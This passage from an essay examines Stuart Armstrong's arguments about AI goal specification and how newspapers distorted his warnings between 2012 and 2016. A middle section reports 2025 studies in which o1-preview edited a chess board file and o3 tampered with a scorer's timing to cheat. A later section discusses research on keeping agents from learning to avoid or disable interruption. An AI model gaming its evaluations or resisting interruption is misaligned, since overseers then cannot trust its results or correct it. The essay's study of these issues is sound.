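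In the book, Armstrong treats goal specification largely as a problem of communication. Our brains are good at understanding other people but bad at instructing computers, and he says that even the best software has about one error in every ten thousand lines. An AI with so much power would have to be "much, much more moral than us", and to program a safe one we would have to solve "nearly all of moral philosophy". The LessWrong announcement, *smarter than us is out*, added that one wrong definition, say of consciousness, could leave us with roughly 0 percent of the value we wanted instead of 99 percent, presumably because a world could meet every other requirement and still have nobody in it to enjoy the result.

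Most readers liked Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*. Goodreads reviewers often recommended it as a first introduction, though several found it thin. One wrote in 2024 that it was too short to argue convincingly for such bold conclusions, but that its arguments were still intuitively plausible.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI, reviewed the book for H+ Magazine. The LessWrong thread quotes him praising it as lucid and free of insider vocabulary, then calling some of its core ideas "highly unrealistic". He doubted very much that analytic philosophers would save the world by formalising human values. Someone, probably Armstrong, replied that philosophers could break the problem into parts, solve some of them in a form that would fit any AI design, and expose the hidden assumptions in other people's solutions. This is a far weaker claim than that philosophers could solve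 nearly all of moral philosophy, and it is much easier to defend.

Two of the Goodreads reviewers made objections that matter more now than they did then. In September 2015 one of them compared an AI to an expensive lawyer, whom you pay partly to work out what you really want and talk you out of requests you'd regret. Smarter workers generally need less exact instructions, so why would a smarter machine need more?

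In the other review, from February 2016, the reviewer objected to an example in which someone has to define a person by limbs and other body parts before ordering an AI to fetch one from a burning building. The reviewer thought this was like explaining addition to a computer by starting with voltages. Neural networks learn from examples what a person is, and nobody gives a self-driving car a list of every object it mustn't hit.

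### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

These two reviewers were right about understanding. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and the ones people use in 2026 don't need a definition of a person. If you ask one to keep viruses out of your inbox, it will normally understand that you still want your email. Matthew Barnett made the general argument in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could already judge outcomes about as well as most people, and that this part of the problem had turned out easier than those who warned about it expected.

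Defenders of the old examples reply that they never expected a superintelligence to be confused about what people want. The virus filter knows that its customers would like to live, but it kills them because its goal doesn't include what they would like. The comparison with a lawyer fails for the same reason. A good lawyer works out what you want and then tries to get it for you, but a con man may work it out just as carefully in order to cheat you. Programmers also can't leave the whole problem to the machine, because they could trust its help only if it already had safe goals.

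The first reviewer also hoped that very capable AIs would discover the correct morality for themselves. Armstrong gives reasons to doubt this in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper for philosophers. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goals can exist. If so, intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But even if such agents can exist, people might never build them, so we can't infer from the paper how real AIs are likely to behave.

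Armstrong's statements fit both sides of this dispute. In the interview he said the hard part was designing a "motivation structure", and he allowed for putting the goal into the AI by "one or another method", which could include training. This claim concerns what the machine pursues, and the success of language models doesn't refute it. The book's emphasis on exact instructions reflects an older view in which people write the goals out by hand, and on that point the critics have the stronger argument.

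Two studies from 2025 examined what models do when they can take a forbidden or unwanted shortcut. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer it ran on. In some games, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that recorded the board to put itself in a winning position. But the model may have taken the instruction to win literally, so this may show only that the instruction was too loose.

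Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of the research organisation METR reported clearer cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. They asked another OpenAI model, o3, to make some software run faster. In one attempt, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, submitted it, and tampered with how the program timed it. When the researchers asked o3 about this kind of cheating, it acknowledged that users wouldn't want it. It cheated far more on tasks where it could see how the scoring worked.

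So o3 could say what people wanted and still do something else, as the defenders' reply would lead us to expect. The likely cause also resembles the mistake in the virus filter. Developers reward a model for scores that stand in for what they want, so the model may learn to get high scores by any means that works. They don't have to define a good human life for this kind of training, but they still have to decide what earns the reward. The stakes were tiny compared with those in Armstrong's examples. o3 cheated on tests, and METR's researchers caught it by checking its work, whereas nobody in his stories can stop the machine.

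## How did the press report him?

Most people who heard about Armstrong's virus filter or his bunkers read about them in news stories, some of which were rewrites of other stories. In five cases between 2012 and 2016, we can compare the coverage with what he said, or at least with the quotes reporters attributed to him.

### Wired, May 2012

Wired's British website made him sound less worried than he was. Its headline was "AI uprising: humans will be outsourced, not obliterated", but Armstrong was warning about obliteration. He linked to the article on LessWrong, in *Short article on AI in UK online Wired*. The link dates the article to 17 May 2012 and contains a better title, "the dangers of an AI smarter than us". In his summary of the article, the risk came from the other powers of intelligence, not from "shambling robots".

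The writer had also interviewed Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. One LessWrong reader said the article was probably the best press the institute had ever had, because it was mostly quotations and the writer didn't argue with them. The same reader found the title misleading, since the article soon moved from outsourcing to extinction. But the reader thought this might help, because people who see a headline about outsourcing don't immediately think of the Terminator.

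The readers also found mistakes. One person who had spoken to Wired complained that the writer had misspelled his name and misquoted him, and later said the article had been corrected. Another reader checked the source for a claim that some AI researchers put the risk as high as 50 percent, and thought it didn't support the claim. Some quotations were accurate but too compressed to follow, such as a remark about the number of jumps "from village idiot to Einstein", which made sense only to people who knew a particular LessWrong essay.

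According to the passages that LessWrong readers copied out, Armstrong also felt it would "perhaps be best not to create AI at all". Commenters objected that a single cheater could defeat such a policy. Two years later, he gave Metro a weaker recommendation, saying that people needed to start making AIs safe.

### Radio 4 and The Telegraph, January 2014

FHI's archived media list includes a Telegraph story, "Mass unemployment fears over Google artificial intelligence plans", and *Today* on BBC Radio 4, both featuring Armstrong. The Oxford Martin School reproduced a report that opens with his warning about jobs and quotes him from the programme. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor on BBC Radio to discuss Google's acquistion of "Deep Mind*, he took part in the discussion with Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial. The Oxford Martin School also lists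 a similar story in its media coverage for January 2014, so the broadcast was almost certainly that month.

In the short summary of the interview published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong first praised Google for setting up an ethics board after it bought DeepMind, and then raised the possibility of rapid job losses and mass surveillance. The newspaper report began with mass unemployment and a "stark warning", and readers learned only in the third paragraph that he welcomed the board.

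The headline was fairly accurate. Armstrong did say "mass unemployment in a variety of professions", and he named logistics, administration and insurance underwriting as especially vulnerable. The reporter was less accurate about Shanahan, writing that he "backed up" these concerns but quoting him as saying that the effects were very difficult to predict and that earlier technologies had often created jobs while destroying others.

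The report doesn't mention extinction. Armstrong had talked about what he called short-term risks, which he could connect to a news event. Other papers covered the same event less soberly. Imperial's notice, for example, links to a Daily Mail story about whether Google's "robot army" could behave like humans.

### The Next Web and HuffPost UK, March 2014

Six weeks later, Armstrong told The Next Web that his biggest problem was disbelief. He said people are badly equipped to deal with unlikely events that would have enormous effects, and that they put extinction in a special mental category, perhaps "apocalypses and religions or crazy people". He called unemployment a "perfectly respectable" fear. He said people took much more interest when he talked about everybody losing their job, which was "somehow more 'real'" to them, than when he talked about the end of the species.

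This was only his impression, but the press was interested in jobs. The Future of Humanity Institute's list for January to July 2014 includes well over a dozen articles about machines and employment, from papers including the Financial Times, The Economist and the Wall Street Journal. Few of these were probably about Armstrong. Two other Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, had recently estimated that computers could take over about half of American jobs within a decade or two.

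The Next Web's editors nevertheless chose a headline about extinction, "Artificial Intelligence could kill us all". Perhaps they and Armstrong were both right about what interests people. Readers may click on a story about extinction because it's entertaining, and then worry about losing their jobs.

Armstrong told the interviewer to forget about the Terminator, but the article shows a photograph of a full-scale Terminator a few lines later. Its other pictures include HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the robot boy from *A.I.*, WALL-E and an internet joke about killing all humans. The only real robots pictured are in a car factory. The writer ends by wondering whether the Terminator films might become a documentary after all.

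Other outlets brought up the film while telling readers to ignore it. Metro US began its interview with "Forget the Terminator" and then asked Armstrong whether he was just scaremongering. He answered that he wasn't saying the sky was falling immediately, only that even a small chance of disaster was worth dealing with. According to the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom also complained to Channel 4 News that people concentrated on the plots of *Terminator* and *Blade Runner* instead of on how AI was really developing. As late as 2023, Armstrong told the film magazine *Empire* that "all AI movies get it really, really wrong".

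The Terminator was hard to avoid because Armstrong needed to say which fear he didn't mean, and the film was widely known. MIRI also opens its page for his *Smarter Than Us* by telling readers to forget "lumbering Terminators". An editor illustrating such an article could easily find pictures of Terminators, but there was no superintelligence to photograph.

HuffPost UK then retold the Next Web interview under two headlines. One accurately reported that "Oxford University's Stuart Armstrong" had called AI an "extinction risk". The other was "Super-Intelligent Computers Could Enslave Humanity Says Oxford University. (Or They'll Just Kill Us.)" Armstrong hadn't mentioned enslavement in the interview, and nothing in HuffPost's article explains the word. The closest thing he had described was the bunkers, which HuffPost left out. The second headline also attributed one researcher's opinion to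 the whole university, and the article called him a professor when he was a research fellow.

HuffPost made smaller changes that are easier to miss. Armstrong thought near-total unemployment would be the first effect of human-level AI, whenever it came. HuffPost wrote "near-term (and near total) unemployment", which changes a claim about the order of events into one about how soon they would happen. It also quoted his virus filter example but cut the next sentence, in which he admitted that the example was rather silly.

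HuffPost kept some of the doubt, writing in its second paragraph that almost everything about the development of AI is uncertain. Further down, the writer added that "we're nowhere near it", which was more reassuring than Armstrong had been. He thought AI probably wouldn't come soon, but said nobody could be entirely confident of that.

### The heroin drips, June 2015

The strangest story began with a report in The Telegraph in June 2015. The Daily Mail retold it on 29 June, and Porter (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Is A Very Real Threat*, a blog post from the next day, retold the Mail's version. Porter says that Armstrong had spoken at a London conference on artificial intelligence the previous weekend, which would be 27 and 28 June. (He also moves Oxford University to London, so he may not be reliable on details.)

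The technology site HotHardware based its article on The Telegraph's report. HotHardware's article and Porter's share two quotations almost word for word, which are probably close to what The Telegraph printed. In one, Armstrong says "there is a risk of this kind of pernicious behavior". In the other, he says that an AI will be under the controls people gave it, but that "these may not be the controls that were meant".

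He illustrated this with two commands. An AI told to "prevent human suffering" might kill everyone, because dead people don't suffer. One told to "keep humans safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". This is the bunker example from the year before with happiness added to the goal, so the coffins are for safety and the heroin is presumably for happiness.

HotHardware's headline was "Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans, Sustain Us With 'Heroin Drips'". It left out the command that leads to the heroin drips in Armstrong's example, which turned a warning about careless instructions into a forecast of what machines will do to us. The article gives the command further down, with the word "might", but only after telling readers that, according to Armstrong, people were "precariously close" to creating computers that "will ultimately wipe out mankind".

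Two outlets reported on Armstrong's subject fifteen months apart, one describing it as nowhere near and the other as precariously close, although his view of the timing had hardly changed. According to Porter, the Mail called Armstrong's remarks a "prediction". Porter seems to have doubted that description, because where he repeats that Armstrong "predicts" something, he adds "warned" in square brackets.

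The Mail also grouped Armstrong with more famous people. Porter's summary includes Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. It also includes two warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who compared AI to summoning a demon and thought something seriously dangerous might happen in as few as five years. Armstrong had always allowed for five years, but as the early end of a very wide range. A reader skimming all three men's remarks could easily have concluded that an Oxford professor expected disaster by 2020.

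Three months later, Armstrong wrote an article of his own for General Electric's website. He began by asking which party would win the American election of 2040 and whether people would remember Google fondly in 2090. He wrote that the right answer to such questions was something like "I don't know, it could go either way", followed by some arguments for each side.

Armstrong could also be very quotable. According to HotHardware, he told The Telegraph that humans steer the future because we're the smartest, and that we'll hand machines "the steering wheel" once they become smarter. The publisher's description of *Smarter Than Us* uses nearly the same words, so he had probably prepared the line beforehand. HotHardware's writer took the steering wheel partly literally and discussed self-driving cars.

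### The kill switch, June 2016

In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published a paper on how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. They suggested modest uses. According to the University of Oxford, an operator might take control of a misbehaving robot, get it out of "a delicate situation", or temporarily use it for a task it hadn't learned.

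The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016) carried the line "We'll need an AI kill switch" above a photograph of a small home robot. TechRadar's *Don't panic* said Google was building a kill switch for "dangerous AI" and joked that it would stop "whatever robot army is currently marching on the major capitals of the world". In its newsletter, MIRI (2016) described the coverage as "often hyperbolic" and listed seven outlets, including BBC News, Newsweek and Gizmodo.

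"Kill switch" is misleading because the machine in the paper is restarted after being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong were worried about what it would learn from these interruptions, which isn't a concern if it is shut down for good. TechRadar correctly explained one important point, that designers should keep a machine from wanting to disable the button as well as from being able to.

The "big red button" that journalists liked came from the researchers themselves, who had written in "Safely Interruptible Agents" that an operator might need to press it to stop a harmful series of actions.

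The Economist was much calmer in its article "Frankenstein's paperclips", reprinted in Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*. It mentioned the paper in one bracketed sentence, about adding "off switches" to AI systems, and didn't name Armstrong. "Off switch" is still not quite right, but it doesn't suggest an uprising. In the same article, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis blamed much of the alarm on people who didn't work directly on AI and said that emotive terms created "hysteria", though one of the two people who had just written about a big red button worked for him.

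### Did the vivid examples help?

Armstrong's examples were easy to misreport. An editor could put the heroin or the red button in a headline and leave out the condition that explained it. Armstrong said people already associated extinction with religion and cranks, and his image of drugged people in coffins must have strengthened that association. HotHardware's writer called the story "scary stuff" but said he came back to reality whenever he remembered a video-game character repeatedly walking into a trap.

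Plainer language wouldn't have protected him from misreporting. HuffPost added enslavement to an interview that didn't mention it, and Wired got the danger backwards in a headline. Newspapers covered his comments on jobs without a vivid example because Google had just paid a large sum for DeepMind. When he talked about extinction, he usually had no recent event to point to. Journalists could hardly report that a researcher was still uncertain about something that hadn't happened, so they had to treat his example as the news.

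The examples also preserved the argument surprisingly well as the press retold it. Porter based his account on the Mail's, which was based on The Telegraph's, and his readers could still learn that an AI might follow an instruction exactly and do something terrible. Reporters kept much less of Armstrong's doubt about whether and when this would happen. He tended to express it in separate sentences, which they could cut without spoiling the story. The vivid examples were probably worth using, since they conveyed the least familiar part of his case, but they gave readers a poor idea of how likely he thought any of it was.

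It's harder to say what readers believed afterward. Porter, who had never heard of Armstrong, sided with a PC World journalist who thought fears of a robot apocalypse might be overblown but wanted researchers to think about security. He concluded that people should heed the warnings, but his examples were mostly of deliberate misuse by criminals, oppressive governments and armies, while Armstrong had been talking about accidents. Porter and HotHardware's writer are only two readers, and both were writing for an audience. To measure the effect on public opinion, someone would have to survey people before and after they read such a story, with separate questions about accidents and deliberate misuse.
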